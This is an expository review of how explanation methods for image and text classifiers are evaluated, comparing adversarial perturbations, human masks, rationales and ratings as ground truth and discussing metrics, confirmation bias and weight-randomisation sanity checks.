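# Adversarial perturbations and human annotations as ground truth for evaluating explanation methods

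## Explanation methods, ground truth and adversarial examples

An explanation method, or explainer, is a procedure that marks which parts of an input a machine-learning model's output depended on. Researchers developed many of the standard explainers between 2013 and 2017, mostly for neural networks that classify images. To check whether an explainer's output is correct, evaluators need a ground truth, which is a reference explanation that they treat as correct and score the explainer against. A trained network does not come with one, so evaluators have to supply it. Some ask people to mark the parts of the input that ought to matter. Others alter the input until the prediction changes and treat the altered part as the cause.

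### One image, one prediction

An image classifier such as Inception v3, a convolutional network from the mid-2010s, uses the colour values of a photograph's pixels to compute a score for each of a thousand classes. It outputs the class with the highest score, such as "flower" for a photograph of several blossoms. An attribution map assigns a number to every pixel, or to every segment (a group of neighbouring pixels treated as one feature). These numbers are usually shown as a heat-map over the photograph. If the petals are bright and the leaves are dark, the claim is that the petals had a lot of influence on this network's score for "flower" on this photograph and the leaves had little.

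That claim applies only to one network, one input and one class. A map for "bee" on the same photograph may look quite different, and so may a map for another network that also outputs "flower". The claim is also less precise than the map makes it look, because "influence" can mean how the score would respond to a slight change in a pixel, or how much the score would fall if the pixel's content were missing. Explainers differ in which meaning they start from.

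### How the explainers work

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, starts from missing content. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, using only inputs and outputs. The procedure cuts the image into superpixels, which are segments grouped by appearance. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and records the model's score $f(z)$ for each copy $z$. A vector $z'$ of ones and zeros notes which superpixels stayed visible. LIME then fits a linear model $g(z') = b + w \cdot z'$ by minimising

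$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets further from the original $x$. Each coefficient in $w$ is the attribution of one superpixel, and the user sees a handful of the most important ones. (The formula hides some history. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, found that the 2016 paper leaves out the intercept $b$ and measures distance between images, while the released code fits the intercept and measures distance between the vectors of ones and zeros.)

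Because the copies are random, two runs can give different explanations, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. Using more copies makes the explanations more stable. Praher and colleagues worked with spectrograms, pictures of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. They cut each one into 20 rectangles, which allows about a million combinations of hidden and visible rectangles, and drew 8,192 of these, enough for stable results in a preliminary test. For photographs, Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, chose 512 to balance stability and run time. Other limits remain however many copies are used. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no selection of superpixels can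 explain. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find.

Gradient maps use the other reading of influence, the response to a slight change. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a purely linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c$, in which the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel for class $c$. A deep network's score is far from linear. Close to a given image $I_0$, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives

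$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. At each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. The method appears in later comparisons as "saliency", "classic saliency" or "gradient".

A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the standard network unit that passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, so $x$ plainly matters. But the curve is flat beyond $x = 1$, and the derivative at $x = 2$ is zero. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradients along a straight path to the input $x$ from a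 baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by $x - x' = 2$ gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

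The attributions depend on the baseline. For images, the baseline is usually all black. With that baseline, any black pixel gets an attribution of zero, whatever its effect on the network, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with maps that multiply gradients by pixel values, which would never highlight a black ball on a white background. To reduce the speckle in gradient maps, the SmoothGrad method averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. It works with any other gradient-based explanation method.

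Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU unit whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg et al., 2014), also blocks it wherever the backward signal is negative, which discards the neurons that lower the activation under study. The resulting images are sharp, but they no longer show a true gradient (Springenberg et al. call it "an imputed version"), so the Taylor argument behind gradient maps does not apply to them.

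Grad-CAM works several layers above the pixels. The last convolutional layer of a network holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids of activations that still preserve the layout of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over all positions in each feature map to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, and then compute

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

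The ReLU keeps only the positions that favour class $c$. In AlexNet and VGG-16, two widely used networks of the time, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image. The map becomes a soft blob when enlarged to full size, and an evaluator has to allow for that when checking whether it highlights a small region.

### Why a trained network comes without a ground truth

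The training data pair each image with a label, but neither the data nor the trained network's weights record which pixels produced a given score. Smilkov and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no ground truth existed for attribution maps, and they judged theirs by eye, for instance by whether the highlights stayed on the object. They conceded that the speckle in such maps might be accurate, since the scattered pixels could be central to the network's classification.

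Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test of attribution methods but found none that could separate artefacts of the altered data from faults in the network or in the attribution method. One common test alters the top-ranked pixels and measures the drop in the network's score, but the score may also drop because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. They turned instead to axioms, conditions that every attribution method should meet.

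Axioms narrow the choice of explanation method but don't settle it. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost-sharing, switches the variables from baseline to input one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each variable one half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The methods disagree even though this function is easy to understand, so the opacity of networks is only part of the difficulty. An evaluator also has to define what counts as responsibility for an output before any explanation can be correct.

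Testing explanation methods on very simple models partly solves the problem of missing ground truth. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews as positive or negative. They limited each model to at most ten features per review, so they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is decent evidence that LIME's sampling and fitting work on models of that kind. It is much weaker evidence about deep image classifiers, and such small decision trees can be understood without an explanation method.

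Selvaraju and colleagues evaluated explainers against occlusion maps, which record how the score changes when a mask covers one patch of the image after another. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, and they concluded that Grad-CAM was the more faithful method. But occlusion is itself an explainer, and masked images are again unlike anything in the training data. A correlation of 0.254 also means that Grad-CAM and occlusion rank the patches quite differently, and it does not show which of them is wrong. Hoedt and colleagues argue that because explainers disagree with one another, at least some of them fail to capture what goes on in the network, and that one explainer therefore cannot be the ground truth for another. Agreement would not prove much either, since two methods can share an error.

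### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that evaluations often run together. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) spells out, whether or not the model was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a related warning from the researcher Camburu: a sound argument for the answer to a task is independent of the process by which a model arrived at its own answer. (Usage varies. The "plausibility" in the title of Hoedt and colleagues is what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness.)

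An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that an explanation can be faithful to a classifier even when it seems wrong to people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. A map that highlights the snow is therefore faithful to this classifier, even though snow is an absurd reason to call an animal a wolf. A map that outlined the animal's head would look better to most viewers but would be false. The faithful explanations also helped 27 graduate students recognize the problem. After seeing them, the number who suggested snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

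Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that asking people to rate explanations doesn't prevent this, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also oppose using human-provided gold labels to test faithfulness, because such labels reflect what a model should do rather than what it does. They want evaluators to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a determined search will therefore find some input on which any given method fails.

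### Adversarial examples

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, took a photograph of blossoms that Inception v3 labelled "flower" and altered the pixels of a single blossom. People still see flowers in the altered image, but the network labels it "wolf spider". The difference between the two images looks like random noise. An adversarial perturbation is a change like this one, computed to alter the model's prediction while people would still give the input the same label. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

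Finding one is an optimisation problem. Given a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x' - x \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),\; x' \in C(x)$$

This is the smallest change that alters the prediction. The set $C(x)$ contains any further conditions, such as keeping pixel values within their valid range. A targeted attack must produce a particular label $t$, such as "wolf spider", while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label. The formula does not include people's labels, so the small size of the change serves as a proxy for the requirement that those labels stay the same.

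Attackers commonly settle for an approximate solution, which they reach in many small steps:

$$\tilde{x}_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\Bigl(\tilde{x}_n - \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{\tilde{x}} L(f(\tilde{x}_n), t)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The attacker starts from the clean image and computes the gradient of the loss $L$, which measures how far the network's output is from the target $t$, with respect to every pixel. This is the same kind of backward pass that produces a gradient map, and it requires access to the network's weights, which stay fixed throughout. The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every pixel moves by the same small amount $\eta$ towards a lower loss. Clipping then limits each pixel's total change from its original value to at most $\epsilon$. The attacker repeats these steps until the label changes or the maximum number of rounds is reached,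 which Hoedt and colleagues set to 100 for images. The resulting perturbation stays within the bound $\epsilon$ but is not guaranteed to be the smallest that would have worked.

Göpfert and colleagues attribute the success of such small steps to the number of inputs. Even a linear model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights $w_i$, shifting every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, shifting each input value by 0.01 raises the score by about 15.

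Praher and colleagues used the Carlini & Wagner attack on a convolutional network that labels short excerpts of music as containing singing or not. The attack minimises $\lVert \delta \rVert^2 + \alpha L$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\alpha$ weights changing the prediction against keeping the perturbation small. With up to 1,000 rounds per excerpt, it succeeded on 28.4% of excerpts when it altered the spectrogram and on 60.5% when it altered the raw waveform. Tests built on such attacks can therefore cover only the inputs on which an attack worked, and these may not be typical.

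The conditions in $C(x)$ also determine where the input may change. Without a restriction on location, the perturbation can spread over the whole input. Selvaraju and colleagues attacked VGG-16 on a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat until it gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. They then computed Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat, and these still highlighted the animals. This is less surprising given that neither map was for "airliner". A localised attack changes pixels only inside a chosen region, as with the single blossom. An adversarial patch also occupies one small area, but there is no limit on how much each pixel may change. The patch is clearly visible, but people still name the flowers.

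### Two candidates for the ground truth

With an adversarial example, the experimenter has the original input, the altered copy and the exact difference between them, and knows that the prediction changed. Praher and colleagues propose this difference as the ground truth that an explainer should recover, but they add that when a perturbation covers the whole input, nobody knows in advance which part of the perturbation changed the prediction.

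The other candidate is a human annotation, meaning a box, mask, gaze map or marked passage that records what people consider relevant to the label. Evaluators can then measure, for instance, how much of an attribution map falls inside the mask. Göpfert and colleagues cite adversarial examples as proof that people and networks can differ dramatically, though they grant that it is tempting to judge explainers by what a human observer thinks should be relevant. On the altered photograph, an annotator would outline the blossoms and find nothing to mark for "wolf spider", whereas the experimenter would point to the one blossom that the attack altered to change the prediction. Evaluators have to decide which of these references, if either, tests faithfulness.

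## Human annotations as ground truth

Most of the boxes and masks that evaluators compare with attribution maps come from datasets built to train object detectors. Annotators get a photograph and a list of categories, then draw a box around every dog, for example, or trace its outline. They have no particular classifier in mind, and nobody asks them why the photograph should count as a picture of a dog. The evaluator later decides that the marked region is the one that should have mattered to the classifier. This practice is still common. *ConEx* (2026), which presents a new explainer, compares five explainers by how closely their maps match object regions that people marked.

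A gaze map is a heat map of where people looked in an image. An eye tracker records where participants' gaze rests while they view the image, usually during a task such as naming what it shows. An attribution map has the same format, so the two are easy to compare numerically. But people also look at things that have no bearing on the label, such as a face in the background of a street scene.

With text, researchers do ask annotators for reasons. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer, called rationales. The tasks include deciding whether a film review is positive and whether a clinical trial found that a treatment had an effect. Doctors marked some of the trial reports, while freelancers and crowd workers marked film reviews and Wikipedia passages. On the six datasets where DeYoung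 and colleagues could measure agreement, the annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.62 and 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In several datasets, the original annotators had marked enough text to justify the answer but not all the text that supports it. An explainer that points to an equally good but unmarked sentence then scores lower, so the team collected complete markings for part of the data.

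Human annotations depend on how the instructions are worded. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) gave crowd workers film reviews and multiple-choice questions, always with the correct answer attached, and varied the instructions. Under one version, workers marked the words that "support" the answer, and under another, the words "critical for predicting" it. Under the most precise version, they marked a word if removing it would lower their own confidence in the answer, and this produced the shortest markings. Some explainers scored better against the markings from one set of instructions than against those from another, although the explainers and models were the same. The choice of workers also made a difference. On the multiple-choice questions, about 17% of the annotations from workers with an approval rate above 80% marked no words at all,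 even though the workers had been warned in the instructions that such work would be rejected.

People can also judge an explanation after the explainer has produced it. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate-speech detection, instructs evaluators to score highlighted words from 1 to 5 according to whether the words make sense from a human perspective and whether the evaluator would select similar ones to justify the given label. These ratings serve as the reference instead of a mask.

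### Pointing game, intersection over union and mask share

The evaluator then needs to score how well an attribution map fits the mask. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the simplest metric, the pointing game. The evaluator counts a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution lies on an object of the right category, and the score is the share of hits. They also counted a hit if the pixel was up to 15 pixels outside the object, because one of the explainers produced maps only 7 cells wide.

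The other two scores use more of the map. Let $A_i \geq 0$ be the attribution of pixel $i$ and $M$ the set of pixels in the mask. Let $E$ be the set of pixels that remain when the evaluator applies a threshold to the map, for instance by keeping the top fifth. Then

$$\text{intersection over union} = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|E \cup M|}, \qquad \text{mask share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} A_i}{\sum_{i} A_i}$$

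Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, is 1 if the explanation and the mask coincide and 0 if they don't touch. The mask share is the fraction of all attribution that falls inside the mask, and it needs no threshold. (It also appears in the literature as the energy-based pointing game and as relevance mass accuracy.)

Take an image of 10 by 10 pixels in which the annotator's mask covers 20 pixels. An explainer marks 20 pixels as important, with equal attribution, and 12 of them lie inside the mask. The two sets together cover 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 pixels, so the intersection over union is 12/28, or 0.43. The mask share is 12/20, or 0.60. Other explanations of the same image would score as follows:

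| The explanation marks | Intersection over union | Mask share | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels, 12 of them in the mask | 0.43 | 0.60 | depends on the strongest pixel |
| 5 pixels, all in the mask | 0.25 | 1.00 | hit |
| all 100 pixels equally | 0.20 | 0.20 | no strongest pixel |
| 20 pixels, none in the mask | 0 | 0 | miss |

The row with 5 pixels shows that the scores can disagree. If the network recognises the dog by its ears, a map of the ears is correct and gets a full mask share, but its intersection over union is poor. Zhang and colleagues found a similar disagreement. Their explainer passes a signal from the class output backwards through the network's positive connections. They also tried a contrastive version, which subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant" to keep only the parts that set the elephant apart. On the GoogleNet network, the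 contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on one photograph collection, against 79.3% for the original version. It did much worse on a task that required a box overlapping the annotator's box by at least half, with 57.0% errors against 38.7%.

The form of the reference also matters. Suppose the 20-pixel object sits in a rectangular box of 36 pixels. An explanation that traces the object perfectly scores 1 against the mask but 20/36, or 0.56, against the box. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) tested four explainers against four forms of reference (region, boundary, box and point), all derived from the same masks. They ranked the combinations by score, first on the continuous maps and then on thresholded ones. On simple synthetic images the two rankings were fairly similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and −1 the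 reverse. On chest CT scans tau was −0.17, and the best-scoring form of reference changed for three of the four explainers. Text has the same problem. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports a correlation of 0.01 between two measures of agreement with human rationales, one based on intersection over union and the other on how the explainer ranks the words.

A raw score also means little without a baseline. Zhang and colleagues included one that ignores the network and always points at the centre of the image. It scored 69.5% on the collection where plain gradient maps scored between 76.0% and 79.3%, and it beat one established explainer on one of the networks. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so pointing there is often correct. On a harder subset, with small objects and at least one other category in view, the baseline scored 42.6%.

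### When the model used the background

A more serious problem is that a correct explanation can score badly even if the evaluator chooses a good way to measure the distance between a map and a mask. Suppose that the network in the 10 by 10 example had learned to recognise the class from its surroundings, as the husky classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues did with snow, and that its output depended only on 20 background pixels. The correct explanation marks those 20 pixels. It scores 0 on intersection over union and mask share, and misses in the pointing game, while an explainer that wrongly outlined the object would score 1. Twenty pixels chosen at random would hit the mask about four times and have an intersection over union of 4/36, or 0.11, so the correct explanation does worse than guessing.

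Agreement with a mask therefore tests faithfulness only under the assumption that the model relied on what the annotator marked. How strong this assumption must be depends on the score. The pointing game requires only that the most influential pixel lies on the object. The mask share requires that nothing outside the mask had any influence, since otherwise a correct map scores lower. Intersection over union also requires that the model used the whole object, although a classifier may need only part of it, such as an ear.

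Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, call the assumption that classifiers rely on human-like features erroneous, and cite work on networks that exploit biases and shortcuts in their training data. Their claim is too strong if it means that networks never use the object being classified, but an evaluator can't assume that they do. DeYoung and colleagues describe agreement with human rationales as a measure of plausibility, and say that it doesn't establish whether the model relied on the marked passage. Karagoz and colleagues likewise write that a high score does not establish faithfulness.

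Zhang and colleagues' own examples show how easy it is to make this assumption. In one photograph, the map for "sink" lands on the faucet. They list this as a failure and say that the network's attention "falsely focuses" on the faucet because faucets and sinks often occur together. But a network trained on such photographs may well have used the faucet to recognise sinks, in which case the map is right. Elsewhere in the paper, the map for "father" concentrates on the child, and they conclude that the classifier's notion of a father depends on the presence of a child. In both cases the map highlights something other than the named object, and nothing in the maps explains why they treat one as a localisation error and the other as a discovery about the model.

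High accuracy on ordinary test data isn't enough to show that a model used the marked region, since a snow detector would also do well on test photographs in which wolves stand in snow and huskies don't. The way the data were made can provide independent evidence. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them, such as the colour of a particular object. If the generator chooses colours at random, the rest of the scene doesn't reveal the answer, so a network that keeps answering correctly must be using the object. The benchmark evaluates explanations only for questions that the network answered correctly, and reports separate results for those where it gave the answer a probability above 0.99999. It also provides two reference regions, one covering only the queried object and the other covering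 all the objects in the scene. The second allows for a network that needs the other objects to identify the queried one.

Real photographs and texts rarely come with such guarantees, so the evaluator has to experiment on the model. With a photograph, one can paste the object onto other backgrounds, or remove it and leave the background, to see whether the prediction depends on the object. DeYoung and colleagues run a similar test on text, separately from measuring agreement with people. They delete the passage that the explanation selected and subtract the model's new probability for its original answer from the old one. A large drop suggests that the model needed the passage. Doing the same with the passage that annotators marked would show, for each text, whether the assumption that the model relies on it is at all plausible. Chiang and Lee, in their most precise instruction, asked workers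 to judge whether confidence would fall without a given word, and deletion tests this directly on the model.

Experiments like these also make the annotation less important. If the evaluator has to alter inputs to check whether the mask is a fair reference, most of the evidence about faithfulness comes from the alterations, and the mask mainly helps the evaluator choose which region to alter. Masks can still save work, since someone who has shown on a few hundred images that a network depends on the objects might reasonably use masks alone for the next ten thousand. This extrapolation is weakest for the images that the network gets wrong, which are often the ones people most want explained.

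Without such evidence, a low score may mean that the explainer missed what the network used, or that the network used something the annotator didn't mark. Averaging over many images doesn't distinguish the two, because a network biased towards backgrounds has that bias on every image of the class. A high score is ambiguous too. Karagoz and colleagues point out that a method which behaves like an edge detector can agree well with masks while being insensitive to the model's parameters. An explainer tuned for agreement with people would also score well whether or not it reflected what the network used, hence the charge of confirmation bias.

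### Ratings of finished explanations

Ratings don't require choosing a threshold or a form of reference, and they also work for explanations that are not maps. The largest benchmark of this kind is PASTA, introduced in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024). It covers 1,000 images from four datasets, several image classifiers and 20 explainers. Fourteen of the explainers produce attribution maps, and the other six list weighted concepts such as "wheel" or "pointed arch". Twenty-four people in India, aged 19 to 37, received some training in deep learning and the explainers, then rated the explanations on a five-point scale. Each explanation received ratings from five of them on six questions, for a total of 633,000 ratings.

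The first question was "Is the provided explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?" The others asked whether the explanation can be trusted, whether it is easy to understand, and whether people of any background could understand it. For the last two, the raters saw a blurred, cropped or otherwise altered version of the image and judged how much the explanation had changed. One alteration was slight and meant to preserve the prediction, while the other was strong and meant to change it.

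The raters preferred attribution maps to lists of concepts, and their favourites included LIME and SHAP, which both work by altering the input. They found the explanations fairly easy to understand (mean 3.46 out of 5) but less consistent with their own reasoning (mean 2.83). Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the ratings with four automatic measures of faithfulness, all based on altering the pixels that the explanation ranks high or low. The correlations were close to zero, ranging from −0.05 to 0.11 for the first question, depending on the measure and the type of correlation.

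This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's general argument that people can't see whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. It is weaker evidence than the size of the dataset suggests, because the automatic measures also showed little difference between the explainers. On the measure that Kazmierczak and colleagues treat as the most advanced, every explainer's average faithfulness was between 0.11 and 0.15 on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 0.02 on the other two main networks. A measure that gives nearly every explainer the same average can't correlate strongly with anyone's preferences among them. The ratings may also reflect these particular raters more than people in general. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes an online survey of students and research staff in which those who had used explainers before leaned towards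 one method, while those without that experience preferred another.

In a follow-up, Kazmierczak and colleagues asked 15 of the raters to write down what made them assign an image to the predicted class and to draw boxes around the parts that helped. Lists of concepts got slightly higher ratings when their wording was closer to what the raters had written. For attribution maps, the raters' answers to the first four questions correlated with the total attribution outside their own boxes but not with the total inside. So a person's boxes and ratings aren't interchangeable, even though both count as human judgement of what matters.

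Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings and used it to guide RISE, an explainer that hides random parts of an image and records how the classifier's score changes. With a moderate weight on predicted ratings, RISE's maps became somewhat tidier. With weight on predicted ratings alone, the maps highlighted spurious regions and left out others. They had warned that an explainer optimised in this way would fail to reflect the classifier's true behaviour.

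Human judgement can enter in another way, with the model's output as the standard. Colin and colleagues showed participants images together with a classifier's predictions and attribution maps, and then asked them to predict its output on new images without any maps. They defined the usefulness of an explainer after $K$ training images as

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

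where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output, $\psi^{(K)}$ is a participant who trained with maps and $\psi^{(0)}$ one who trained on the same images without them. A pleasing map that misleads people about the classifier lowers the score, and nobody has to assume that the classifier uses the object. In the study, which had 1,150 participants in all, one classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. People who had trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of its outputs in the last session, against 62.9% for those who had trained without maps. On photographs from ImageNet, half of which the classifier had got wrong, none of the six explainers helped, with overall scores between 0.90 and 1.00. That result alone can't show whether the maps were unfaithful or merely too hard to learn from, since the test requires an explanation to be both correct and readable.

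## The charge of confirmation bias, and replies to it

Human annotations are open to the charge of confirmation bias because they record what people think should matter, while a model can use features that people would not, as the husky classifier did with snow. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that nothing in ordinary training prevents this. When the model's features differ from the annotated ones, an explainer that marks the annotated region gets a high score for a false explanation.

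The argument is valid, but it only shows that such errors are possible. How often they occur depends on the model and its training data. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) cite two studies that found a mismatch between the model and the reference. Makino and colleagues found in 2022 that networks and human annotators relied on different features in a medical imaging task. Faber and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained on synthetic data don't always use the features that designers built into the data for them, so the problem isn't limited to human annotations.

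*Position* (2026) argues that people construct every ground truth in machine learning, and recommends building several for the same problem and comparing the results. If that is right, a mask can't be disqualified just because people made it, since any other reference also depends on somebody's choices. The objection must instead be that a mask records where the object is, while the evaluator wants to know what the model used.

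### Biased evaluators and unsuitable masks

Confirmation bias is only part of what critics tend to call by that name. An evaluator shows confirmation bias when she looks at a map, sees the bird outlined as she expected, and concludes that the explainer works. She has to see the map, or at least know what it looks like, before she decides. If someone drew a mask years earlier for an object-detection dataset, the mask may be the wrong reference, but it can't be biased towards an explanation that didn't exist yet, and the overlap score is plain arithmetic.

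It matters whether the problem is confirmation bias or an unsuitable mask, because the remedy for one wouldn't solve the other. Hiding the explainers' names from the evaluator, or setting the criteria in advance, would reduce confirmation bias. Checking that the model depends on the marked object would justify using the mask, but evaluators could still prefer tidy maps.

Expectations can also enter a mask-based evaluation through the choice of network, dataset or threshold. An evaluator who tries several combinations and keeps the one with the best overlap has selected for the expected result, even if every mask was drawn before the evaluation. Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, say they chose their network partly because explainers were more effective on it than on other pre-trained networks. This is a common and understandable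 way to set up an experiment, but it means the maps in the study were selected partly for looking reasonable.

### Randomisation tests

The clearest evidence that a good-looking map can mislead comes from experiments that randomise a trained network's weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and computed new maps after each step. They tested Inception v3 on photographs and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Randomising all the weights erases everything the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning has to change.

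Randomizing parts of the network changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation to get finer detail.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network, the Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a junco still showed the shape of the bird. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and the map's rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The correlation stayed high only when they ignored the signs. The bird remained visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still resembles the picture. The effect is strongest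 for handwritten digits, whose black background gets no attribution.

In another experiment they shuffled the training labels and trained new networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled data. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps again changed a lot, and Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but still gave positive scores to most of each digit. A viewer who didn't know about the shuffled labels could easily have accepted these maps.

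Adebayo and colleagues use a tiny network to show how a map can look right without any training. The network slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image $x$, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results. For a pixel away from the border, the derivative of the output is

$$\frac{\partial\, l(x)}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if not. The derivative therefore depends only on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. In an evenly coloured area the pattern is the same everywhere, and the map is flat. At an edge the pattern differs from its surroundings, so the edge shows up in the map, and this happens with random weights too. They think that something similar may hold for deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

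An edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image without using a model, produces pictures very similar to some of these maps. The edges often lie on whatever seems relevant to the label, so a person who takes them for an explanation of the prediction is "at risk of confirmation bias", as Adebayo and colleagues put it.

They compared maps with one another and with edge detectors, not with masks. But the results support the warning by Karagoz and colleagues about explainers that behave like edge detectors. An explainer whose maps don't depend on the network's weights would score equally well against masks on a trained network and on one that can't classify images. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do well on other metrics even though they are insensitive to the weights.

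*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the verdict on guided backpropagation, reporting that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task. It uses pictures that combine two things, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave maps visibly different from those of a random network. So guided backpropagation's maps can depend on the model. The test images are probably part of the problem, because when a photograph contains one main object, a faithful map and an edge map can differ only slightly. Masks of the main object in such photographs are a weak test for the same reason.

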